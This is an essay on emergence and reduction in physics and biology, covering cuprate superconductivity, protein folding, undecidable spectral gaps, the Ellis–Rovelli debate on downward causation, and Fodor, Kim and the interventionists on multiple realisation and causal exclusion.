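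A newer approach trains a neural network to take a pattern of spins as input and return its amplitude. Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer introduced it in 2017, and on a lattice of 100 spins their energies were accurate to better than one part in a thousand. The computer adjusts the network to make the energy as low as possible. The energy cannot fall below the true minimum, so any reduction brings it closer to the correct value, but a state with nearly the right energy may still have the wrong kind of order.

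Quantum computers remove the memory problem, because 50 quantum bits can hold any state of 50 spins. Whether they outperform ordinary computers depends on the task. In March 2025 the company D-Wave reported that its quantum processor had followed the changing state of magnets with hundreds of spins, a task it described as beyond classical methods. Joseph Tindall and colleagues soon used tensor networks to reach similar accuracy for several of the same lattices. In October 2025 Google reported an experiment on 65 quantum bits that it estimated would take a leading supercomputer 13,000 times as long.

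Matrix product states and Monte Carlo without a sign problem both come with error estimates that do not depend on knowing the answer, so Laughlin and Pines's description of approximate methods as an art guided by experiment does not fit them. The difficulty of a calculation depends much more on entanglement and the sign problem than on the number of particles. But no known method handles every system, and the cuprates are among the hard ones.

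### Cuprates: three states with nearly the same energy

Cuprates are layered copper oxides, and many superconduct above the boiling point of nitrogen. Most theorists study them through the *Hubbard model*, which keeps only the electrons on a square lattice of copper sites. An electron hops to a neighbouring site with strength t and diagonally with strength t′, and two electrons on the same site raise the energy by U. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold one of each, so even an 8 × 8 lattice has 4⁶⁴ possible arrangements, about 3 × 10³⁸.

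*Variational Monte Carlo for the Hubbard model* (2026) lists the few cases that physicists can solve exactly. One is a one-dimensional chain. Another is the square lattice with one electron per site and no diagonal hopping (t′ = 0), where the sign problem disappears. Neither describes a superconducting cuprate, in which chemists have typically removed about a tenth to a fifth of those electrons. *Sign-Free Evidence for a d-Wave Superfluid Stiffness Dome* (2026) points out that diagonal hopping brings the sign problem back even with one electron per site.

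The main question is what the electrons do at the lowest temperatures. They may form a uniform superconductor of the *d-wave* type seen in cuprates, in which the wave function of a pair changes sign under a quarter-turn. Or the missing electrons, called holes, may line up in stripes with magnetic regions between them. In 2020 Mingpu Qin and colleagues found stripes and no superconductivity in the pure model (t′ = 0). In 2024 an overlapping group led by Hao Xu found both together when t′ was included. Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, find that with one electron in eight removed, uniform superconductivity, superconducting stripes and non-superconducting stripes differ in energy by only around a thousandth of t, with or without t′.

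In a cuprate, t is roughly a third of an electronvolt, so this difference corresponds to about 4 kelvin. A method with a slightly larger bias towards the wrong state will give the wrong answer, which may be why competent groups have disagreed for so long.

Other recent calculations find superconductivity under different conditions. *Cuprate d-wave superconductivity based on nonperturbative many-body theory for spin fluctuation* (2026) finds it on a 32 × 32 lattice with an approximate theory, even at t′ = 0. *Coexisting magnetic, charge, and superconducting orders in the two-dimensional Hubbard model* (2026) finds all three orders together at a weaker repulsion, U = 4t. *Sign-Free Evidence for a d-Wave Superfluid Stiffness Dome* uses the same repulsion and reports signs of superconductivity with only 1 to 7 per cent of the electrons missing. In November 2025, researchers at Quantinuum used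 a quantum computer to measure d-wave pairing in an approximate lowest-energy state of a modified Hubbard lattice.

Laughlin and Pines wrote that deduction from microphysics "probably cannot explain as a matter of principle" either the high transition temperatures of cuprates or their strange behaviour above those temperatures. Physicists still have no agreed calculation of why some cuprates superconduct at several times the temperature of others, or of why the resistance of many rises linearly with temperature. The Hubbard model leaves out the oxygen atoms, the vibrations of the crystal and the repulsion between electrons on different sites, so even an exact solution might not settle these questions.

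But superconductivity in the cuprates can still be linked to microphysics. In 2025 Zhi-Hao Cui and colleagues started from the electrons and nuclei of several real cuprates and solved the equation approximately for small fragments embedded in the crystal. They reproduced two known trends: superconductivity strengthens when pressure squeezes the copper-oxide layers, and it varies with the number of layers stacked together. They did not derive a transition temperature from first principles, but their calculations would be unlikely to explain differences between materials if there were no link to microphysics.

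Laughlin and Pines also say that when several kinds of order compete, the outcome depends on subtleties "often beyond our ken". The near tie found by Chen and colleagues supports this. It also weakens the case for treating the cuprates as protectorates, because if a difference of a thousandth of t can determine which order wins, the result is highly sensitive to microscopic detail. Broken symmetry fixes the flux quantum of a superconducting cuprate, as in any other superconductor, but it does not determine whether a given compound superconducts or at what temperature.

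### Proteins and the search for middle-sized laws

*The Middle Way* proposes that undiscovered organising principles operate at *mesoscopic* scales, between small molecules and bulk matter. Some of the evidence comes from glasses, which at low temperatures all have a heat capacity proportional to temperature, even when they are made of very different substances. Nobody had convincingly identified the microscopic motions responsible. The most important examples are proteins.

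A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in well under a second. *The Middle Way* explains this with an *energy landscape*, in which each point is a shape and its height is that shape's energy. The landscape of a random chain is rugged, with many unrelated valleys of similar depth, because no single shape can satisfy all the attractions and repulsions between its parts. Natural proteins are "minimally frustrated", meaning that one shape satisfies nearly all the interactions at once, so their landscape is a funnel in which almost any downhill path leads to the folded state.

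The essay asks whether there is a "funnel protectorate". Its best evidence is that sequences that look almost unrelated can all fold into the shape of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Proteins' folding routes also depend more on their final shape than on their exact sequence. Function can survive sequence changes too, since one individual may carry slightly different versions of an enzyme that all do the same job.

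*The Middle Way* also says that computing a protein's structure from its sequence is fundamentally impossible unless some principle protects the calculation. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median backbone error of about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. By the essay's reasoning, this suggests that such protection exists. A program could hardly learn to predict the shapes of new proteins from known ones if small differences in sequence usually led to unrelated shapes.

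AlphaFold, however, learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had already determined, rather than deriving structures from microphysics. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. Laughlin and Pines could fairly call this an art keyed to experiment. AlphaFold doesn't supply the missing principle either, since it has tens of millions of adjustable numbers and no short statement of why they work. In *Mesoscopic Lawlessness*, Laughlin asks for "quantitative relationships among their measured properties that are always true", and considers the evidence for such laws in proteins spotty and mixed.

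Atomic simulations are better evidence about whether folding can be derived from microphysics. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated 12 small proteins, of 10 to 80 amino acids, as they repeatedly folded into their known structures. They did not program those structures into the simulation. They calculated the forces between atoms from a classical formula with constants fitted partly to experiments, so the simulation links folding to atoms but does not derive it from the Schrödinger equation.

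Funnels seem to be real, but most random chains of amino acids have none, whereas any stable crystal carries sound waves. Proteins have funnels because organisms whose proteins folded reliably left more descendants, and *The Middle Way* itself raises the possibility that evolution is the source of the protection. That protection is incomplete. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one amino acid leaves haemoglobin folded much as before but makes the molecules clump together.

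Small numbers are another obstacle to exact laws at this scale. According to a commentary on the essay published by SFI Press, the Santa Fe Institute's publisher, the smallest bacteria have fewer than 100 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. If 100 ribosomes go at random to two daughter cells, each cell typically gets 50, give or take 5.

### A magnet that runs a program

These difficulties could all be merely practical. But a result about infinite magnets provides the kind of example Laughlin and Pines need, a system whose behaviour is fixed by its microscopic rules yet impossible to derive from them.

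In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the *halting problem* is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a program could use it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then do the opposite. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) transferred this result to the Ising model, the lattice of two-valued spins also used to study critical points.

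They begin with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all update by the same rule, which looks only at a cell and its neighbours. Some automata are *universal*: given the right starting row, they can run any program. Gu and colleagues stack the successive rows to make a two-dimensional lattice and choose couplings that make the energy lowest when every row follows correctly from the one before. Pairwise couplings are enough for this. For example, if a, b and c are spins with values 0 or 1, the energy

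E = 3c + ab − 2ac − 2bc

is 0 when c is 1 exactly if both a and b are 1, and at least 1 otherwise. A block of spins with this energy therefore computes "a and b" simply by being in its lowest state. Similar blocks perform the other logical operations, and a repeating pattern of them runs the automaton. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting row.

Added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 1 or all 0 depending on the state of one cell, make the result visible at large scales. The magnetisation of the whole lattice then depends on what the program does in the long run. An algorithm that could calculate the magnetisation from the couplings and the field for every such lattice would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The same holds for the correlation length and many other averages.

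It also follows that nobody can prove the magnetisation of some particular lattices from the usual axioms of mathematics. If there were always a proof, a computer could list all possible proofs until it reached the right one, which would be an algorithm for calculating the magnetisation. Gu and colleagues conclude that macroscopic laws about such quantities cannot follow from microphysics, and that even a complete theory of everything might not be enough to understand large-scale order.

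### The undecidable spectral gap

The lattice of Gu and colleagues needs a specially prepared edge. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) avoid this requirement in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*. For every whole number n, they construct a quantum system H(n) on a square lattice where every site is alike and interacts only with its neighbours. If a certain universal computer halts on input n, H(n) has a single lowest-energy state with a gap of at least 1 above it. If the computer runs for ever, the energies rise continuously from the lowest state, with no gap.

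The digits of n enter as the digits of an angle in the interaction between neighbours, and a quantum routine reads them off and passes them to the computer. The whole computation is contained in one unchanging state,

(1/√T) × (|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T−1⟩|ψ_{T−1}⟩)

where ψₜ is the state of the computer after t steps, and the number beside it works as a clock. This is the lowest-energy state of a chain whose interactions only check that each step follows from the last. A further term adds energy if the computer halts.

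This is not enough on its own, because the added energy is spread over the whole history and falls to zero as the chain grows. Cubitt and colleagues therefore lay the computations out on a pattern of tiles discovered by Raphael Robinson. The tiles have marked edges that must match, and they can match everywhere only by forming a pattern that never repeats and contains squares of every size 4, 16, 64 and so on. One copy of the computer runs along an edge of each square. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. The number of these squares grows with the area of the lattice, so the total energy grows without limit. Finally, they couple this energy to a well-known system without a gap. If the program halts, the growing energy raises all the states of that system and leaves one isolated state at the lowest energy.

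The theorem of Hastings and Michalakis on the quantum Hall effect assumes a gap, and no procedure can check that assumption for every system. Later work has found other uncomputable properties. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) describes a family of systems with exactly one phase transition, whose position no algorithm can calculate.

### Finite samples

One obvious objection is that no sample is infinite. A finite lattice has finitely many states, which a computer could work through given enough time. In *Undecidability in Physics* (2024), Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues accept this. They say that an undecidable problem must involve an infinity somewhere, such as infinitely many particles, and that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model, not the physical system. An experimenter who measures the gap of a real sample will always get some answer.

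Gu and colleagues respond that physicists need infinite systems, because phase transitions and the renormalisation group are defined only for them. That response is weak if the infinite lattice is just an approximation to a large one, as Butterfield argues about phase transitions. But in these models it can be a bad approximation. A lattice of H(n) that is too small for the program to finish looks as though it has no gap, and at some larger size a gap of 1 suddenly appears. Nobody can calculate a general upper limit on that size, because checking finite lattices up to the limit would then solve the halting problem. So extrapolating from small lattices to large ones, as simulators routinely do, cannot always work.

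Extrapolation has given conflicting answers for a real magnet, the kagome antiferromagnet, in which spins on a lattice of corner-sharing triangles each favour pointing opposite to their neighbours. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, recount that large tensor-network simulations first gave strong evidence of a gap, and that later ones found signs that there is none. They give an algorithm that proves upper limits on the gap of an infinite system, free of edge effects, and these limits can be brought arbitrarily close to the true value. For the kagome magnet, it has so far proved an upper limit of 0.94 times the coupling between spins. They also prove that no algorithm can do the same for lower limits in every system. This does not make the kagome question undecidable, and a proof for that one magnet may well exist.

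The properties of finite systems can also be extremely hard to calculate. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete problems about finite spin glasses, which are magnets whose couplings conflict at random. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time. In *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems*, Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson (2025) proved that it is PSPACE-complete to find the value that an average property of a finite chain settles to after an unlimited time. Even a quantum computer is therefore not expected to find this value efficiently in general.

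These results limit calculation more than they limit laws about real materials. A cooling spin glass gets stuck in one of many local energy minima instead of reaching its lowest-energy state, so predicting its behaviour may not require finding that state. Devulapalli and colleagues show that a quantum computer can efficiently decide whether a finite system settles within a reasonable time, which is as long as an experimenter can wait.

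The undecidable models are also very sensitive to small changes. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia examined a one-dimensional version from 2020, in which marker sites divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computer. The length of the segments depends on exact cancellations between energies. A segment of ten sites lowers the energy by at most about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻³⁰⁸, in units of the basic interaction. Adding any fixed energy to each marker, however small, overwhelms this effect for all segments beyond a certain length. One then needs to check only a finite number of chains, so the gap becomes decidable. It is unknown whether the two-dimensional model is equally sensitive, and its tiling may be harder to disrupt.

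Undecidability gives Laughlin and Pines a case of deductive autonomy, because the interactions determine whether there is a gap, yet for some of these systems no proof can establish whether one exists. But it does little to explain protectorates. In H(n), changing one distant digit of an interaction can create or destroy the gap, whereas the Hall conductance and the law of sound persist under almost any small change to the forces. The undecidable lattices are closer to Broad's emergent wholes, whose properties are both fragile and impossible to deduce.

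## Brains and organisms: Ellis against Rovelli

In the undecidable lattices, the interactions between sites fix whether there is a gap, even if nobody can prove it either way. The cosmologist George Ellis makes a stronger claim about living things, that the microphysics of a brain does not fix what the brain will do. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis 2020) defends this claim against the theoretical physicist Carlo Rovelli and includes an edited version of their correspondence.

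Ellis and Rovelli agree on a good deal. In *Physics and the Real World*, published in *Physics Today*, Ellis had already written that the laws of complex systems are largely independent of low-level physics, which is why biologists need not study quantum field theory. Rovelli accepts that people need higher-level concepts to understand the world. They disagree about whether microphysics determines everything that happens.

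### An effective theory at each level

Ellis divides nature into eight levels: particles and nuclei, atoms and electrons, biomolecules, cells, physiological systems such as the circulation, individuals, society, and the environment. For him, a level exists if it has an effective theory, which he defines as "a reliable relation between initial conditions described by effective variables" and outcomes at the same level. In symbols,

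ET(a): v → o

where v describes the initial conditions, o is the outcome and a stands for the parameters of the relation. The relation can be exact or statistical. The theory is *well posed* if, for given parameters, each v leads to only one o.

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations for nerve fibres are one of his examples. The variables include the voltage across the fibre's membrane, the parameters include how easily ions pass through it, and the outcome is an electrical pulse that travels along the fibre.

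Ellis holds that no level is more fundamental than the others. One of his reasons is that nobody has a final theory, so every theory physicists use is effective. This is weak support for equality, because Fermi's theory follows from the theory of the W boson and not the other way round, even though both are only effective. His main reason is that higher levels act on lower ones, as well as lower on higher. The biologist Denis Noble had argued that no level in an organism has a privileged causal role. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (Ellis, 2020) extends this to physics as a principle of equal causal validity.

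The same paper argues that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations cannot come from physics alone, because their constants are not fundamental and depend on what the organism needs. But the stiffness of a crystal is not a fundamental constant either, and physicists calculate it from electrons and nuclei. The constants of a nerve fibre depend on the proteins in its membrane. Evolution explains why the animal has those proteins, but their atoms can still fully determine how they behave.

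A different argument starts from multiple realisation. A mouse grows because its cells divide, but the molecules in a dividing cell could be arranged in countless ways. Ellis calls these arrangements an *equivalence class*, because the cell divides whichever one it has. A law about dividing cells is therefore a law about a whole class of molecular arrangements. He argues that only the higher-level concept picks out the class, because nothing in a list of positions and velocities marks some arrangements as a dividing cell. He concludes that the higher-level variable is "the real effective variable in the dynamics".

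### Organising principles as attractors

In Ellis's view, organising principles shape what an organism does, and "the lower level components come along for the ride". These principles work as *attractors*, states that a system approaches from many starting points.

Homeostasis, the regulation of conditions inside the body, is his central example. Suppose that the level of sugar in the blood, x, returns to a set point s at a rate proportional to how far away it is:

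dx/dt = −k(x − s)

The distance between x and s halves every (ln 2)/k, whatever value x starts from. A pancreas can produce this behaviour by releasing insulin, and so can an electronic pump with a glucose sensor.

Ellis applies the same idea to evolution. Natural selection repeatedly produces similar solutions to the same need, such as the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins. He also counts the free energy principle, a theory of how organisms and brains maintain themselves, as an organising principle that does not follow from microphysical laws.

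Attractors give biological laws a good deal of explanatory autonomy, because we can predict blood sugar from x, s and k without knowing about molecules. But they do not show that the laws cannot be derived from lower-level facts. An engineer can derive the pump's set point from its circuit and program. The attractor also depends on the mechanism. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, and blood sugar no longer returns to its set point.

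Ellis compares these principles to the protectorates of Laughlin and Pines, but he misquotes them. His quotation begins with a sentence about organising principles that "cannot be deduced from microscopics even in principle". Neither that sentence nor the phrase "even in principle" appears in *The Theory of Everything*. Laughlin and Pines do say of two effects that "neither of these things can be deduced from microscopics", and later that deducing organising principles is "in general, impossible". The sentence Ellis attributes to them is close to their view but more sweeping.

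Ellis's reordering of the quotation changes its meaning more. He puts the statement about crystals first, followed by the claim that "they" would stay exact under a different Theory of Everything. In the original, that claim comes first and concerns only the flux quantum and the quantum Hall effect. The difference matters for biology because a heartbeat is much more like the sound in a crystal, whose speed depends on the atoms, than like the Hall resistance.

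### Downward causation and the starting gun

*Downward causation* is the effect of a higher-level state on lower-level parts. For Ellis, it works mainly by changing constraints, which limit how particles can move. For example, when the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes, a protein pore called a voltage-gated ion channel changes shape, and ions can pass through. The laws for the ions stay the same, but their Hamiltonian now contains a term that varies with time.

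Ellis compares this to a pendulum whose length changes. A pendulum 1 metre long takes about 2 seconds to swing back and forth. If somebody shortens the string to 25 centimetres, it takes 1 second. The law of the pendulum has not changed, but one cannot predict the motion without knowing what the person will do.

Ellis's biological example is the heart. Cells in the sinoatrial node, the heart's natural pacemaker, produce a rhythm that belongs to the whole circuit and controls when ions flow through individual channels. Ellis accepts that if nothing else changes, the initial state of the molecules is enough to predict the heartbeat. But when a starting gun fires and an athlete begins to run, her heart speeds up and molecules that carry energy move differently in her muscles. Nobody could have predicted this from the state of her heart, or even of her heart and brain together, because the shot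 came from outside both.

From this Ellis draws a general distinction between two kinds of emergence. *Synchronic* emergence takes place over times so short that the constraints hardly change, and he grants that microphysics then determines the outcome. *Diachronic* emergence takes place over longer times, in which the constraints change. When a person learns something, for instance, the connections between neurons grow stronger or weaker, which later alters the paths of ions. Ellis denies that the initial microphysical state of a brain determines its behaviour over these longer times.

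### Rovelli's reply

Rovelli claims that the initial microphysical state determines the probabilities of everything that happens later. He argues that Ellis's examples do not count against this, because the higher-level cause in each is itself a microphysical configuration.

Rovelli illustrates this with a drop of water on a beach in Marseille. Nobody could calculate its motion from the gravity of every grain of matter in the solar system, but we can easily estimate the tide by treating the moon, the sun and Jupiter as single bodies. The estimate shows that Jupiter lifts the drop very slightly. "Planet" is not a term of microphysics, yet Jupiter's pull is only the combined pull of its grains. He sees no difference between Jupiter's effect on the drop and the effect of a person's excitement on the electrons in her body.

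His other example is chess on two planets that look exactly alike, except that the rules on one allow a player to castle after moving the king. The games may develop differently because of the rules, but players who remember different rules must have different synapses. Rovelli concludes that a difference in context always requires a microphysical difference.

This is supervenience, and it does not prove that micro laws are complete, because a believer in special laws for living matter could also accept that the players' brains differ. But the example does show that Ellis cannot treat the context as something added to the microphysics.

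Rovelli argues for completeness by induction. Physicists have found no phenomenon that violates the micro laws within their range of validity, and the difficulty of calculating what a brain does shows only that our tools are limited. Ellis asks how far that range extends. The question is fair, because the most accurate tests involve atoms and small molecules, and nobody has followed every particle in a brain. But Ellis makes little use of this gap. He accepts that the micro laws are immutable and unaffected by context, so he needs another reason to think they leave outcomes open.

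### Unpredictable outcomes and incomplete laws

Rovelli's claim would be false if two situations could match in every microscopic detail, including their surroundings, and still differ in the probabilities of what happens next. To refute the claim, Ellis needs to show that this is possible, and showing that nobody can predict an outcome is not enough.

The starting gun shows that a runner is an open system, whose own microscopic state does not fix what she will do. But the same is true of a stone that somebody is about to kick. Rovelli had already said that the microscopic description must include the surroundings. Ellis calls this the "whole universe gambit", though over short times the description needs to cover much less than the universe. Nothing travels faster than light, so only events within about 300,000 kilometres can affect what the runner does in the next second, and that region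 includes the gun and the person who fires it.

A physicist who describes only the pendulum has to add its changing length as a separate, time-dependent term. If the description also includes the string and the person pulling it, the length follows from how the particles move. Similarly, the voltage that opens an ion channel comes from the ions on either side of the membrane. The time-dependent term therefore shows that the description covers only part of the system.

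Ellis's concession about short times makes this problem worse for him. He accepts that, once the constraints are in place, microphysics alone determines the next step. That step leaves the particles in a new arrangement, which includes any new constraints, and the same reasoning applies to the step after it. A lifetime of learning is made up of such steps, so Ellis would need to identify one at which something besides the particles and their surroundings changed the constraints.

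Quantum mechanics gives only the probability that an excited atom will emit a photon in the next second. Ellis points out that such events can have large effects. For example, cosmic rays cause errors in computer memories and can cause cancer by damaging genes. If he is right that the chance is irreducible, determinism is false. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) object in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that much of the debate about free will starts by assuming determinism.

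But Rovelli's claim is about probabilities, so it does not need determinism. Two identical atoms can have the same chance of emitting a photon and still emit at different times. Ellis replies that "statistics don't cut it", because Rovelli's emails contained particular words that need explaining. But if a quantum event happens by chance, a higher-level principle does not explain its exact outcome either. It could explain the outcome only by changing the probabilities, and Ellis accepts that quantum theory predicts the statistics correctly. He and Drossel have proposed that large-scale surroundings bring about quantum collapse, which might challenge closure, but he does not use that proposal here.

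*Selection from randomness.* A fast water molecule hits each molecular machine in a cell about every 10⁻¹³ seconds. Ellis argues that these collisions erase the details of the initial state, and that organisms then select the outcomes they need. Molecular machines do use random motion in this way. Some have parts that use energy to allow a useful movement and block the reverse. But the selecting parts are also made of atoms, and the collisions that look random to a biologist may still follow the micro laws exactly.

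One chaotic rule is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop any whole part and repeat. Two starting numbers that differ by a billionth will differ by more than a tenth after 27 steps. No one with a slightly inaccurate starting number can predict the sequence for long, but the rule fixes every step.

The weather may have an even stricter limit, which Ellis calls the real butterfly effect. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that even unlimited improvements in measurement might not extend forecasts beyond a fixed time, because errors spread faster among small eddies than among large ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, if an error takes a time T to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large, the step before it takes only 0.63T, the one before that 0.40T, and so on. The steps add up to at most about 2.7T, however small the first eddies are. Ellis notes that later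 work found this behaviour only for some initial conditions. In real air, viscosity also smooths out the smallest eddies, so the series ends. Even a strict limit on forecasts would not mean that air in one exact state had several possible futures.

Ellis adds that nobody can specify an initial state with infinite precision, and cites the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin. They go beyond a limit on measurement and suggest that classical quantities do not *have* infinitely many digits. Chaos would then produce real indeterminism, as new digits came into existence by chance. This would make classical physics resemble quantum physics, but brains still could not control which digits appeared.

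Ellis argues from multiple realisation that information from outside cannot determine a unique microscopic state of the brain, because many such states correspond to the same mental state. This inference confuses starting from a mental state with starting from an exact brain state. A person's mental state and the news they hear do not determine where each ion goes next, just as a temperature of 100 °C does not determine where each molecule in a kettle goes. But the exact state of the brain, together with the exact light and sound that reach it, might still determine both where each ion goes and which mental state follows.

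Most of these arguments, then, concern unpredictability. Quantum chance goes further and rules out determinism, but it leaves the probabilities complete.

### Reasons, books and closure

Ellis also argues, in an essay quoted in *Another attempt to rescue free will* (2020), that if determinism were true, the initial state of the universe would already have contained the words of every book, and no author's logical thinking would have played a causal role. The biologist Jerry Coyne replies in *George Ellis responds to my criticism of his argument for free will* (2020) that a person's character consists of molecular changes in the brain, which obey the laws of physics like everything else.

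Coyne's answer leaves room for thinking to be a cause. Even if the early universe determined the words of *Das Kapital*, the chain of events still ran through Marx's reasoning, and different reasoning would have led to a different book. A pocket calculator is a similar case. Electrons follow physical laws through its circuits, and it displays 12 for 7 + 5 because engineers designed those circuits to follow arithmetic. Both explanations are correct, and the arithmetical one does not require any electron to violate physical laws.

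Ellis also uses "causal closure" differently from Rovelli. Rovelli means that the initial conditions and the laws determine what follows, or its probabilities. Ellis calls such a theory well posed, and uses "closure" to cover everything that brings about a particular outcome, including the origin of the initial conditions. *Quantum physics and biology* (2023) takes the same view. It counts the reason for writing an algorithm among the causes of electron flow in a computer, and the coldness of the sea among the reasons Arctic cod have antifreeze proteins. It adds that physical laws alone determine only what is possible.

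That is true of laws alone, since every prediction also needs initial conditions. A biologist who left out the cold sea would not understand the cod, but the sea and the cod's ancestors had microscopic states too. Ellis's use of "closure" is therefore compatible with Rovelli's, and Ellis and Rovelli can't settle their disagreement by choosing between definitions.

### Money and Gresham's law

Ellis's argument about classes of microscopic states is more promising because it does not require the micro laws to be incomplete. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar argument in 1974 about the *special sciences*, meaning all sciences except fundamental physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same legal value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other.

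Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event. But one payment may involve a string of shells, another a banknote and another a signature on a cheque, and these have no interesting physical property in common. On the usual account, reducing a law of the form "S leads to T" requires a physical kind that matches S, another that matches T, and a physical law that connects them. The only physical description of all money would be an enormous list joined by "or". Fodor denied that such a list is a kind, or that a statement connecting two such lists is a law of physics. He therefore concluded that Gresham's law does not reduce to physics, even though every payment obeys physical laws.

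The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked why such a varied collection should obey a single law at all. He compared it to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A thousand tests on jadeite are poor evidence about nephrite, so jade is not a good subject for laws. If pain in humans and pain in Martians had equally little in common, we should expect a separate law for each, and each could have its own local reduction. If they had enough in common to obey one law, a reduction could be based on that common feature.

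Money shows how the common feature can be real without being a property of the material. People expect others to accept shells, notes and coins at an agreed value. If others must accept a worn coin at the same value as a full one, people gain by spending the worn one. This explains why Gresham's law covers so many materials, and why it can fail when sellers can refuse bad coins. The expectations depend on people's brains and habits, so the explanation has a lower-level basis even though the coins share no chemistry. *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* criticises Fodor for treating this kind of agreement as a coincidence with no lower-level explanation, and calls his view "effective dualism".

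Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, objected to another step in Fodor's argument. He saw no good reason why a law could not contain "or". He also argued that a physical account of one payment still explains it, even if the account is long and applies to nothing else. Some people prefer explanations that cover many cases and others prefer detailed ones, and Sober did not think either preference was objectively better.

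Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, disagrees about the last point. He uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a square peg 15/16 of an inch wide passes through a square hole 1 inch wide but not through a round hole 1 inch across. The peg's diagonal is about 1.33 inches, so it cannot fit through the round hole if the peg and board are rigid. The chemistry of the peg and board does not matter once we know their sizes and that they are rigid.

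Putnam supported this by noting that pegs of many materials behave alike. Haug argues that the explanation in terms of shape would be better even if such a peg could be made from only one material, because it leaves out irrelevant quantities, such as the angles between chemical bonds. Explanatory autonomy therefore does not require multiple realisation, and Woodward's example of fragile human and Martian psychologies showed that multiple realisation does not guarantee it either.

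Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question whether multiple realisation is common. *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* discusses one of their examples, ferrets in which experimenters had redirected nerves from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but they did worse than normal ferrets on some fine visual tasks. Polger and Shapiro infer that the rewired and normal ferrets do not share the same visual state. They also point out that the rewired region developed columns of cells like those in the normal visual region, so the two realisations may not be different enough to count as multiple realisation.

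This sets the standard too high, because it requires different mechanisms to have exactly the same effects. Water and oil share a law, the same flow equation, even though their viscosities differ. Likewise, the ferrets share some visual abilities but not others. The similar columns help explain the shared abilities, which is a reason to look for what different mechanisms have in common.

### Kim's exclusion argument

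Fodor's position leaves the higher level with laws of its own while physics governs every event. Kim argued that this is unstable, because it leaves nothing for the higher level to cause. Let M be the runner's hearing of the gun, P the physical state of her brain at that moment, and P* the contraction of her muscles just afterwards. His argument then runs as follows:

1. **Closure.** If P* has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. (If chance is involved, the physical cause fixes the probability of P*.)
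2. **Supervenience.** M depends on P, so there can be no difference in what she hears without some physical difference.
3. **Distinctness.** M is not identical to P, because other physical states would also count as hearing the gun.
4. **Exclusion.** An event does not have two separate sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is *overdetermined*, as when two bullets hit a victim's heart together.
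5. **No overdetermination.** M and P are not like two bullets, either of which would have been enough without the other.
6. **Conclusion.** P causes P*, and M does not.

The argument also applies to mental effects. Hearing the gun could cause a decision to run only by causing the brain state on which the decision depends, and according to the argument, P causes that brain state.

A common objection is that the reasoning would also seem to deprive temperature and stiffness of their effects, and that nothing would cause anything if the tower of effective theories has no bottom. Kim replied that a whole can have effects that none of its parts has. A heavy table does, because its weight is a physical property of the whole table. In his view, the argument threatens only properties that are supposedly distinct from all of the whole's physical properties. This reply preserves the table's effects,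 but it helps the special sciences only to the extent that their properties are also physical properties of wholes.

Ellis rejects closure, though his arguments do not refute the version of it in the first premise. Rovelli in effect rejects distinctness for individual cases, since he says that a person's excitement *is* a microphysical configuration. The interventionists reject exclusion.

### The cause that makes the difference

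Woodward (2021), in *Downward Causation Defended*, counts X as a cause of Y if manipulating X in a suitable way changes Y. Firing the starting gun makes a runner hear it, which changes the movement of ions in her muscles. On this account downward causation is an ordinary fact, and Woodward describes his view as similar to Ellis's in many respects. He adds that the effect must be roughly the same however one brings about the higher-level state. Total cholesterol fails this condition as a cause of heart disease because it combines a kind that raises the risk with one that does not.

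Christian List and Peter Menzies used a related idea in 2009 to argue that a higher-level state can be a cause when its realiser is not. For them, a cause has to make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not have occurred without it. Their argument resembles a well-known example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. If the card had not been scarlet, it might well have been crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked, but if it had not been red, the pigeon would not have pecked. The card's redness, rather than its particular shade, therefore made the difference.

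The runner's brain works in the same way if many slightly different states all count as hearing the gun and all make her run. She would still have heard the shot and run if one ion had been elsewhere, but she would have stayed on the line if she had not heard it. In such cases, hearing the shot excludes the exact physical state as a cause, which is the reverse of what Kim intended. If a tiny change in her brain would have kept her on the line, the exact state would matter. For List and Menzies, whether exclusion holds depends on the facts of each case.

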